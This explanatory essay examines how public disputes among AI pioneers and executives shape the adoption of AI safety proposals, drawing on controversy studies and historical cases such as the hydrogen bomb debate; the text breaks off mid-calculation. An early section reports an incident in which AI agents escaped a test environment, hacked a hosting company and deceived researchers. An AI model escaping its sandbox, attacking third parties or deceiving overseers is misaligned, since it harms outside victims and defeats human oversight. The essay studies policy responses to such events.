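# How disputes among prominent figures shape which AI safety proposals get adopted

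## Safety proposals, the people who argue over them, and what adoption means

A safety proposal is a specific measure meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a pause in training stronger systems, a law on testing or a rule that a company sets for itself. A fairly small number of well-known scientists, executives and critics argue over these measures in public, while legislators, diplomats and company boards decide which to adopt. It is hard to say how much the public disputes affect those decisions, partly because the most famous people in the field contradict one another.

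Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. They won it for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). These networks learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of internal settings, and nearly all current AI uses them. LeCun did postdoctoral work under Hinton, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs from the early 1990s, according to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Yoshua Bengio honored with the Turing Award*.

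Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about how dangerous the technology they built is. Hinton told the BBC on 10 September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, according to a Chinese-language article by 董, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*. The next day Bengio wrote that AI systems already had the hacking and persuasion skills to do people serious harm. Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that LeCun is not worried about extinction "at all".

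LeCun and Hinton even interpret the same event differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed the people who designed a leaky environment. Hinton stressed that the agents had worked together and deceived human researchers, as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). Both men still think the agents were pursuing the goal people had given them, which reassures LeCun but alarms Hinton.

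A legislator who wants to defer to the best scientist can't use the prize to choose among the three who share it. Other facts are weak tie-breakers. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, Bengio is the most cited scientist alive according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), and the two laureates on their side outnumber the one on the other. But the three won their award for making networks work, which is a different skill from forecasting what much stronger networks will do, and nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction. Hinton concedes that experts are guessing at the odds, as Wood reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (2026).

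### What people propose, and who can adopt it

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the proposals stem from a worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

People use the term "existential risk" loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate treat different terms as interchangeable. Bengio, in a 2023 article, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" while criticising the focus on existential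 risk. Swoboda and colleagues limit the term to extinction, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or a dystopia with no way out. Swoboda and colleagues also distinguish disasters caused by people misusing AI or having accidents with it, for instance by designing a pathogen, from those caused by an AI system pursuing goals that clash with human interests. A measure against misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, might do very little about a system with the wrong goals, so two people who both say they want "safety" can support entirely different proposals.

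Who can adopt a proposal depends on its form. A research programme is the easiest to start, since a university, a funder or a company can begin without anyone else's consent. Bengio, for example, wants more work on monitoring what goes on inside AI systems. A company rule needs only the agreement of the company's leaders, who can also drop it. One company can pause its own training, but pausing everyone's takes a government, and probably several. The open letter of March 2023 faced this difficulty because it called on all AI companies to stop training stronger models for six months. Some people now prefer to talk about pacing, which means being able to slow progress deliberately without necessarily stopping it.

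A proposal for a law is adopted when a legislature passes it. In September 2026 US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Companies can adopt outside evaluation, in which people who do not work for the developer test its models, voluntarily, or a legislature can require it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved from the voluntary approach to the compulsory one. The measures he suggested to Congress on 30 November 2026 included compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). His reason was that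 only a law would bind every company.

### Five stages of adoption

Someone who says that a proposal "succeeded" may mean anything from a mention in a hearing to inspectors at the door. It helps to split adoption into five stages:

1. **Discussed.** People with the power to decide take the proposal up as business.
2. **Endorsed.** Some of them say publicly that they favour it.
3. **Promised.** Those who would have to act commit themselves, with no penalty for breaking their word.
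4. **Made binding.** A law, treaty or contract gives the commitment force.
5. **Carried out.** People do what the measure requires.

The steps do not always happen in this order. A company may run safety tests for years before any law requires them. Still, most proposals that fail do so at one of these steps, and it matters which one.

Prominent figures in AI agreed on a proposal to ban offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In July 2015, AI researchers called for a ban on those "beyond meaningful human control" in the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) gave an early count of 15,178 signatures, and the total has since reached 34,378. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google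 DeepMind and Elon Musk, according to the list in Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots*.

Diplomats have long discussed a treaty on AI weapons. Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute, complained in November 2026 that states were in their fourteenth year of talking. Most countries at that month's United Nations conference in Geneva supported work towards a treaty, according to activists whom the Associated Press quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They made nothing binding, because the convention governing the talks works by consensus and any single country can block a decision. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

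The proposal is still between endorsement and promise after eleven years, even with the support of three Turing laureates and many governments. Agreement among celebrated experts is therefore not enough to get a measure adopted. Disagreement among them may be enough to block one, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### The disputants

Academic pioneers such as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun draw their authority from having invented the methods. Company leaders control the money and the computers, but they disagree about pace. On 15 September 2026 Amodei repeated a call to slow development at a San Francisco conference, while the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia argued for running "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Current and former lab employees can claim inside knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo,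 who resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of companies fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

AI ethics researchers, of whom Timnit Gebru is perhaps the best known, argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does. Safety campaigners such as Tegmark organise letters and press governments for rules. Investors fund AI development and stand to lose money if it is delayed, but warnings about AI do not always deter them. Kennedy remarked in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026) that Amodei had warned Anthropic's recent investors before they bought in.

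Some people belong to more than one of these groups. LeCun is an academic pioneer who now has his own company, AMI Labs, and Hassabis is a Nobel laureate who helps run one of the largest AI developers. An opponent can nearly always describe such a person by whichever role is less flattering.

### How a dispute could change an outcome

A public quarrel might change whom decision-makers believe. Few senators can check a claim about neural networks, so they rely on the credibility of the person making it. Disputants know this and attack each other's credibility. LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and attributed "paranoia" to the AI company staff who follow effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. On the other side, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts sceptics "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that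 they are wrong. Sociologists call this kind of line-drawing between real expertise and the rest "boundary-work". If it succeeds, a proposal can lose support without anyone having found a fault in it.

A dispute might also change what a proposal contains. Hinton thinks the slowdown company leaders have offered is better than nothing but not good enough, and wants the government to have independent evaluators test the models. He says lawmakers responded well to a comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, which checks the safety of medicines. A senator who takes that comparison seriously will probably draft a system of approvals rather than a pause. A measure can therefore keep its name and pass with most of its content changed, which a count of bills by title would miss.

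The quarrel might also change who has the power to decide. Kokotajlo gave up whatever influence he had as an OpenAI employee and later got a hearing in the Senate. Senator Bernie Sanders convened a private briefing on AI for senators in September 2026 and chose Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack, to speak, as Stan reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). LeCun was not among the speakers. A new federal department for AI would shift power much further, because it would take decisions away from the companies altogether.

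### Rival explanations

Each of these effects is plausible, and each has competitors that could have produced the same outcome with no quarrel at all.

Incidents are the most obvious other influence on adoption. About two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Hinton briefed senators, and a senator who left the briefing wanting regulation may have been responding more to the attack than to Hinton.

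Commercial motives are harder to establish. Companies may seek rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, a form of what economists call regulatory capture, and critics have long suspected that warnings of doom also serve as advertising. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. Their argument seems to expose a gap in the critics' case, though one of them works at the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the dispute. The argument also doesn't address what individual companies want from a particular law.

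Elections affect which safety proposals become law because legislators answer to voters and donors as well as to scientists. They also limit the time for passing a bill, which can fail even if every expert supports it. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Congress returned from its recess in September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections, to urgent warnings about AI and little agreement on whether or how to intervene.

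Competition with China is the remaining alternative explanation for which proposals get adopted. *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) quotes John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, who said that month that Congress could put up guardrails against the gravest threats without harming "our ability to stay ahead". A politician who holds that view has a reason to refuse a pause, no matter which laureate asks for it.

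### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to choose between such explanations in a single case. They break a causal claim into the steps it implies, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI testing bill that scientists had fought over in public. If their dispute caused the veto, the governor must have known of their arguments, been undecided when he heard them, and been likely to sign the bill otherwise. Diaries, emails, successive drafts and the wording of the veto message could all provide evidence for or against this.

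Traces differ in what they can prove. What counts is how much more likely a trace is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(trace if the claim is true) ÷ P(trace if the claim is false)

Some invented numbers show how this works. If the claim is true, the governor had almost certainly heard of the fight (say 98%), but this is quite likely even if the claim is false (70%). Finding a trace of it therefore raises the odds only 1.4 times, while establishing that the governor had *not* heard of it cuts them about fifteenfold. Political scientists call this a hoop test: a claim has to pass it, but passing adds little support. A "smoking gun" would be a private memo, written before the veto, in which the governor's adviser changes position and gives one scientist's argument as the reason. Such a memo might turn up 30% of the time if the claim is true and 3% if it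 is false, so finding it multiplies the odds by ten. Not finding it lowers them by only about a quarter, since most advisers don't write such things down.

It would count against the claim if the governor had decided on a veto before the scientists spoke up, or if the staff had written at length about jobs or donors without mentioning the scientists. It would also count against the claim if a state with a similar bill and industry, but no scientific dispute, had reached the same outcome. A speech that quotes a Nobel laureate is weak evidence either way, because politicians often cite prestigious people to support decisions they have already made.

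Dates alone can often rule out a proposed cause. Anthropic had committed itself to independent evaluators by 16 September 2026, so Hinton's call for them in an interview on 24 September cannot have caused that commitment. Anthropic urged Congress to require them only after the interview, but its own commitment came first. Something Hinton said earlier might have caused the commitment, but showing this would require finding the statement and some sign that someone at Anthropic noticed it.

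## What sociologists found about how scientific disputes end

Since the 1970s, sociologists and historians have followed scientific disputes to see how they end. Their field, controversy studies, takes most of its cases from physics, medicine and weapons. It is relevant to AI because physicists and doctors also attack one another's competence, and once a dispute is over, researchers can check whether the attacks changed the result.

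### Weber's gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that violent events in space send out faint ripples called gravitational waves. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them by hanging a large aluminium bar in a vacuum. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate very slightly, and crystals on the bar turned any vibration into an electrical signal.

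Things other than gravitational waves also shake a bar, so Weber set up a second bar in another place and counted the times both signals jumped together. Some of these coincidences happen by chance. To estimate how many, he shifted one recording in time against the other, so that a real wave would no longer appear in both at once, and counted again. He treated any surplus of coincidences in the unshifted recordings as evidence of gravitational waves.

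Feiten writes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber claimed in 1969 to be seeing about seven peaks a day in his search for gravitational waves. This was roughly a thousand times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Six other experiments found no waves.

Six failures sound decisive, but the sociologist Harry Collins, who began interviewing the physicists in 1972, thought that on their own they were not. As Collins (1975), in *The Seven Sexes*, pointed out, a scientist can always answer a failed replication by saying that the other team did the experiment badly. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct sign that someone has exercised it properly is that they get the right result. Collins later called the resulting circle the experimenter's regress:

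1. To learn whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the right result.
3. The right result is a signal if the waves are there and no signal if they aren't.
4. Whether the waves are there is what the physicists wanted to learn in the first place.

Most experiments avoid this problem because everyone agrees on what counts as success. Collins had also studied a kind of laser that even an experienced physicist struggled to build. A working one could vaporise concrete, so nobody argued about whether a laser worked, but Weber's field had no such test.

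The physicists therefore judged the experiments partly by the people who ran them. In Feiten's summary of the interviews, they mentioned a scientist's personality, honesty, nationality and history of failures, the prestige of the university, and whether the scientist worked in industry. Weber criticised all six failed replications, and even his critics found fault with five of them.

By 1975 nearly all physicists had nonetheless concluded that Weber was wrong. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, gives much of the credit to Richard Garwin. Other teams' negative results were ambiguous, because a detector that picked up nothing might mean that there were no waves or that the team lacked skill. Garwin was the first to say flatly in print that Weber's findings were false, and others then did the same. He seems to have been forceful on purpose. A member of his group told Collins that an ordinary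 paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace".

### The objection from truth

The obvious objection is that Weber lost mainly because he was wrong and his critics could show it, and that Collins left this out. Allan Franklin, a historian of physics, has argued for decades that the negative results piled up until rational people had to accept them.

The evidence against Weber was very strong. According to Nautilus, his critics swapped data and computer programs to check one another's work. They ran Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own recordings and still found nothing. They also fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, while Weber's method missed such pulses. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two recordings that turned out to have been made four hours apart. No wave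 could have caused those, so his procedure must have been finding signals in noise. His claim would probably have been rejected even if Garwin had been more polite.

Philosophers have also offered a general way out of the regress. Ian Hacking argued that if scientists see the same dots in a cell through several kinds of microscope that work on different physical principles, it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for them all to produce the same illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* endorses this argument. The argument helps less in Weber's case, because most of his critics had built bars modelled on his.

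In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) answers that Weber could have refused the test pulses by arguing that an electrical pulse may not mimic a gravitational wave, and that he weakened his position by agreeing to the test. Collins also denies having said that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

Collins's more general reply is that he leaves truth out of his explanations as a rule of method. The rule, which sociologists call symmetry, is to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Collins at first thought he was showing that the physical world is a social construct, but by 1981 he had decided that nobody could prove this, as he recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018). He kept the rule because a sociologist who is allowed to answer "they believed it because it was true" will stop asking how they came to believe it.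 The physicists of 1975 didn't know the truth about gravitational waves either, and had to work from experiments and arguments.

This is a good reason to adopt the rule when studying how a dispute ended. But the rule can't support the conclusion that evidence made no difference, because someone who has agreed not to mention a cause can't discover that it was absent. Feiten makes a related point about the interviews, that the physicists' use of personal criteria doesn't prove that no scientific criteria were available. It may also be a mistake to treat evidence and social causes as rivals at all, and *Allan Franklin's Transcendental Physics* challenges Franklin for doing so.

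Collins made up his own mind when physicists detected gravitational waves in September 2015 with a far more sensitive instrument. He read their emails, at first assumed a false alarm, and within three days had decided the signal was the "real thing".

In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), Franklin and Collins re-examined the Weber case together. They now agree that the acceptance of any scientific result has a social component, and they still disagree mainly about method and what particular people intended. They mention in their notes that a panel on gravitational waves at a 1974 conference in Tel Aviv fills 56 printed pages, and the discussion of Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of one page. This counts against the view that Garwin turned the field against Weber's claims. But Franklin heard much harsher remarks about Weber in conversation than he ever found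 in print, so the printed record may omit much of what influenced people.

Most plausibly, the losing side lost because of the evidence, and Garwin at most affected how soon. A few years' difference hardly matters for a scientific theory, but a bill can die in a few weeks, so the same sort of influence could matter much more in a legislature.

### The core set

Very few people decided Weber's case. Collins calls such a group the core set, meaning the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on the disputed question. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) reports that a core set often has about a dozen members, or half a dozen research groups. In a highly specialised science, everyone else waits for the core set to agree.

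People outside the core set tend to become certain sooner than those in it. Members regularly hear their opponents' best arguments, while other scientists get simplified accounts from journals, colleagues and the press. Collins and Evans sum this up as "distance lends enchantment". A legislator who wants to know how unsettled a question is should therefore ask someone who works on it, rather than an eminent scientist in a neighboring field.

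It is unclear who makes up the core set for AI risk. For a narrow question, such as whether a particular model deceives its testers, it would be the researchers who run those tests. Some researchers map who cites whom in AI controversies, which may help identify such groups. But nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause human extinction, so no small group has the standing that the bar-builders had. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and company executives can all claim authority over the question, and there is no procedure for excluding any of them.

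### How disputes close

Scholars call the end of an active dispute its closure. *Scientific Controversies* (1987), a collection edited by the philosophers H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan, distinguishes several kinds of closure.

Most people expect scientific disputes to end through closure by sound argument. For example, most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s, when magnetic measurements showed that the ocean floor was spreading. That evidence persuaded nearly all of them. In closure by consensus, a community comes to agree without a argument that compels it to. Franklin would classify Weber's defeat as closure by sound argument, while Collins would classify it as closure by consensus.

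Closure by procedure happens when a body with authority rules on a dispute. In 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. Opponents forced a referendum the next year, and 58% of the members who voted upheld the decision. The trustees' vote changed the official manual at once, without necessarily persuading the psychiatrists who opposed it.

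Negotiation ends a dispute on terms the parties accept, whether or not anyone has established the facts. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency brought stove makers, state officials and environmentalists together to agree on emission limits for new wood stoves. Finding limits that everyone would accept was easier than determining exactly how much harm the smoke did.

Finally, a dispute may end because people lose interest. Weber published a long defence in 1976, showing that his surplus of coincidences persisted at many settings of the detection threshold. Nautilus reports that nobody tried to answer it. Weber defended his results until he died in 2000.

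A closed dispute can reopen, as happened with the perceptron, an early neural network that most researchers had given up on by the 1970s. Closure also depends on the forum's rules. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, for instance, require consensus, which makes closure by procedure nearly impossible.

### Credibility

Scientists can't repeat every experiment they read about, so they have to decide whom to believe. A person's credibility is how readily a given audience accepts their claims without checking them. A claim can be true and still fail to convince, as The New York Review of Books explains in its account of *Cordelia's Love*, an essay on credibility by the historian Steven Shapin. The title comes from *King Lear*, in which Lear asks his three daughters how much they love him, and Cordelia, who tells the plain truth, loses her inheritance to two sisters who flatter him.

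Shapin's historical work gives the example of Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper who reported seeing swarms of tiny animals in a drop of pond water. No one at the time could match his skill with a microscope, and the Royal Society in London wanted someone to vouch for him. The ministers and lawyers from Delft who did so knew nothing about microscopes, but the gentlemen of the Society considered them trustworthy.

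Most people today have never met the scientists they believe. They judge them by their titles, prizes and positions, and by the word of other experts they haven't met either. Shapin (1995), in *Cordelia's Love*, warns against grand theories of how people gain credibility, since the means may differ from one situation to another. A reputation that persuades other computer scientists may therefore do little for a witness before a Senate committee.

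Relying on reputation can still be reasonable. Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, treats credibility as an indirect sign of reliability, which people use much as a biologist studies a specimen through its image in a microscope. Like a microscope, credibility works better for some things than others. Hinton's reputation, for example, is a better guide to how neural networks learn than to the odds of human extinction.

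Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar concluded that scientists put so much effort into credibility because they treat credit less as a reward than as capital to invest. They drew on the nearly two years Latour spent in the 1970s observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. A grant pays for equipment, the equipment produces data, the data go into papers, and the papers bring recognition that helps win the next grant. Latour and Woolgar called this a cycle of credit. The scientists they studied cared about prizes, but cared more about being able to continue the cycle.

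The cycle helps explain why public disputes over AI get so personal. Someone who damages a rival's credibility also makes it harder for that rival to raise money, hire good people and be listened to next time. Scientists also have a reason to be cautious, since a wild claim puts their own credibility at risk. Laureates near the end of their careers have less need of another grant and are freer to say more, which might make them more candid or just less careful.

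### Boundary-work

People in a dispute can also attack a rival's standing to speak at all. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who introduced the term boundary-work in a 1983 paper, found that scientists change their description of science to suit the competitor they want to keep out. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he argued against the clergy, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he argued against engineers.

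Gieryn described three purposes of boundary-work. Scientists use it to expand into another profession's territory, as Tyndall did with religion. They use it to keep authority and resources for themselves by expelling rivals as frauds or amateurs. Anatomists and philosophers in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Scientists also use it to protect their autonomy from outsiders. In the early 1980s, US officials wanted to restrict the publication of research that might help the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that most of the leaked know-how came from technology, and that basic science should stay open.

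People in the argument over AI can make all of these moves. A computer scientist who gives evidence on unemployment is expanding into economics. Calling a rival "deluded", as LeCun did, is an attempt at expulsion. A company protects its autonomy when it argues that only the people who build frontier models understand them well enough to set the rules.

Boundary-work isn't necessarily unfair. The Edinburgh anatomists had an interest in excluding the phrenologists, but what they said about skulls was also correct. Judging whether an exclusion is fair requires asking what the excluded person knows.

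### Kinds of expertise

Sociologists had shown that official experts weren't the only people with relevant knowledge, but they had no principle for limiting who should contribute. By 2002, Collins and Evans saw this as a problem for their field. They suggested including only people with specialist experience, whether or not they had formal qualifications.

The sociologists started from their own fieldwork. A sociologist who begins studying physicists has no expertise in physics, but after long immersion may acquire interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the work competently with the people who do it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. Science depends on interactional expertise because managers and peer reviewers constantly make decisions about work they have no training in, according to Physics World.

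Collins and Evans's best-known example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north-west of England. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, rain brought radioactive fallout down on the hills there. Government scientists knew about radiation, but the farmers knew how the sheep grazed and how rainwater moved on the fells, and had spent decades farming beside the Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts without certificates. The scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice, and the farmers might have done better with a go-between who could put their points in scientific language.

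Collins and Evans argue that in technical decisions that affect the public, scientists have "nothing special to offer" outside their own specialism and should count as ordinary citizens. If they are right, a Turing Award gives its holder no special authority on how a liability clause will affect start-ups.

The leader of a large physics project can't do all the work of the people under him, but he has usually done similar work and knows what it involves. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise. An AI pioneer who no longer trains frontier models probably has referred expertise about them. He is a better judge of them than a layman and a worse one than the engineers who trained the latest model, though confidentiality rules limit what many of those engineers can say in public.

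Senators without technical expertise still have some basis for judging speakers. Collins and Evans list questions that people can answer with social knowledge alone, such as whether a speaker has made unreliable claims before, contradicts himself, or stands to gain from being believed. These questions are useful but crude. The last one, for example, rules out almost nobody in the AI debate, because nearly everyone in it stands to gain something.

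Credentials can also mislead. Martin Fleischmann, a distinguished chemist with both interactional and contributory expertise, helped found cold fusion and kept believing in it after mainstream science rejected it. Collins and Evans say that the public was right to disregard him, and that it did so simply because it had heard cold fusion had failed. Their example shows that one expert's conviction is weak evidence when most of his peers have examined the claim and rejected it. The example is less helpful when experts are split, as they are over AI.

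### How AIDS activists gained a hearing

The sheep farmers had knowledge but no influence, while AIDS activists in the United States started with little of either. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein traced how they gained both. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS were dying while new drugs went through years of trials. Activists, many from the group ACT UP, wanted faster access to the drugs and fairer trials. Researchers at first saw them as protesters who didn't understand the science.

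Some of the activists set about learning the science. They read journals, went to conferences and picked up the vocabulary of virology and statistics until researchers found them worth talking to. They had gained what Collins and Evans, who mention the case, call interactional expertise. Researchers also needed them because they could plausibly speak for the patients. A trial fails if its subjects drop out, share their pills or secretly take other drugs, and people with AIDS were doing all three.

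The activists also benefited from a dispute among the experts. Some statisticians wanted trials with very uniform patients, to get clean results. Others preferred more varied patients, who would be more like the people doctors treat. The activists sided with the second group, which let them present their moral demand that trials admit more sick people as a position in a respectable scientific argument.

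The activists won seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials, and they helped bring in wider entry rules and earlier access to experimental drugs. Their proposals reached the last of the five stages of adoption, which most AI safety proposals have not. Epstein's study is unusually good evidence that standing can change outcomes, because he could follow the same demands before and after the activists gained standing.

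As the AIDS activists gained standing, those who had mastered the science grew apart from those who hadn't. In 1992 a group of treatment specialists left ACT UP's New York chapter to form their own organisation. After a large European trial found in 1993 that starting the drug AZT early did not prolong life, several leading activists changed their minds and began to ask for more evidence before drugs were approved.

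AIDS activists had leverage because researchers couldn't run trials without patients. AI campaigners can study the subject as those activists did, but they will find it harder to get similar leverage because a company can train a model without the cooperation of anyone who fears it.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people involved with US nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) and found that doubt about the missiles' accuracy figures varied with people's closeness to the work and their commitment to the missiles. The engineers who produced the figures knew how much guesswork went into them, and insiders in a science are often less sure than they seem from a distance. Officials who used the figures and were committed to the missiles had few doubts. Critics of the whole programme, including people who favoured bombers over missiles, doubted the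 figures most.

MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge. Uncertainty is fairly high among the makers, falls to a low point called the certainty trough among committed users, and rises again among the alienated. He offered the curve as a suggestion rather than a measurement, and it doesn't fit every field. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among climate modellers, reported in 2005 that some modellers had grown attached to their models and played down the weaknesses. Scientists who worked with weather observations could be more critical.

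AI seems to fit MacKenzie's curve only partly. As the curve would suggest, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei have all worked on the technology itself and are worried about it, while Nvidia's chief executive, who sells chips to the developers, wants to speed ahead. But LeCun is as close to the invention as Hinton and doesn't share his alarm. Amodei is also hard to place, because he is both a maker and a committed promoter of his technology, and makers and promoters belong at different points on the curve.

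A deeper difficulty is that the missile engineers doubted their technology worked as well as its supporters claimed. A developer who fears that AI will escape human control thinks it will work extremely well, at least at getting things done. He is in the trough on AI's power, where he is confident, and on the slope on its safety, where he is unsure. Many of the critics who dismiss talk of extinction doubt AI's power in the first place.

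The views of a few prominent figures can't show whether developers in general fit the curve, because journalists mostly quote people with strong opinions. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask the same questions of people who train models, people who use them in business and people who do neither, with separate questions about power and safety.

### When a decision can't wait

Weber's critics could take six years because they had no deadline. A governor deciding whether to sign a bill has one, and letting the deadline pass is also a decision. Collins and Evans's central point is that politics moves faster than scientists reach agreement. Policy disputes therefore often end in a vote or a bargain before the factual dispute is settled.

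Voters may also mistake ordinary scientific disagreement for a scandal. They mostly learn science from textbooks, which are written after the arguments have ended and leave them out. When they see experts contradict one another and change their minds in the early years of a dispute, they may conclude that the experts are useless and that anyone's opinion is just as good.

An official doesn't always need the experts to agree, though. Suppose a safety measure costs *C*, a disaster would cost *L* and has probability *p*, and the measure would remove a fraction *r* of that probability. Judged on expected losses alone, the measure is worth adopting when

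*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

A hypothetical testing law that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. A scientist who estimates 2% and one who estimates 20% disagree widely, but both should support the law. Their disagreement affects the decision only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, such as 0.1% and 10%. A measure as expensive as a long worldwide pause would have a higher threshold, and more of the disagreement among experts would affect the decision.

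Even if people agreed on the probability of catastrophe, they would still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of it against cures that might arrive later, and about who should bear the burden. A physicist has no special authority on those questions, so Collins and Evans separate them from the technical ones and argue that every citizen should have a say in them.

Officials who can't wait for the science to be settled also have to choose their experts before anyone knows which ones are right. The senators at Sanders's private briefing, for example, heard one side of an open dispute. Such choices can in turn affect the scientific debate. Collins and Evans note that once a government has acted, scientists may find it harder to maintain their remaining doubts, although public attention can also reopen a controversy.

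## Earlier disputes over dangerous technologies and over AI itself

In the winter of 1949–50, American physicists fought over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and President Harry Truman had to choose between them before anyone knew who was right. Historians can now use the diaries, letters and secret reports of the people involved to check whether the dispute changed his decision. They can also examine whether decisions were changed by three other disputes, over genetic engineering in the 1970s, early neural networks, and software for missile defence in the 1980s.

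### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which the physicists called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. The main fuel is cheap, so the only limit on the size of the explosion is what an aircraft or ship can carry. In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work.

That September an American plane picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Within weeks several scientists were campaigning for the Super. Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942, warned colleagues that America's position would be "hopeless" if the Soviets got it first. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) details how the Nobel laureate Ernest Lawrence and his fellow physicist Luis Alvarez went to Washington to lobby. On 10 October they told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee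 on atomic energy, that the Soviets might be ahead. A week later McMahon gave the same warning to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

The Commission turned to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the Super. But James Conant, the president of Harvard, firmly opposed it, and Oppenheimer later said Conant had influenced him.

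No member at the meeting of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, because it might become "a weapon of genocide" and because atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

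Lee DuBridge, another member, tried to work out what the Super would add militarily. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only

1,000^(2/3) = 100

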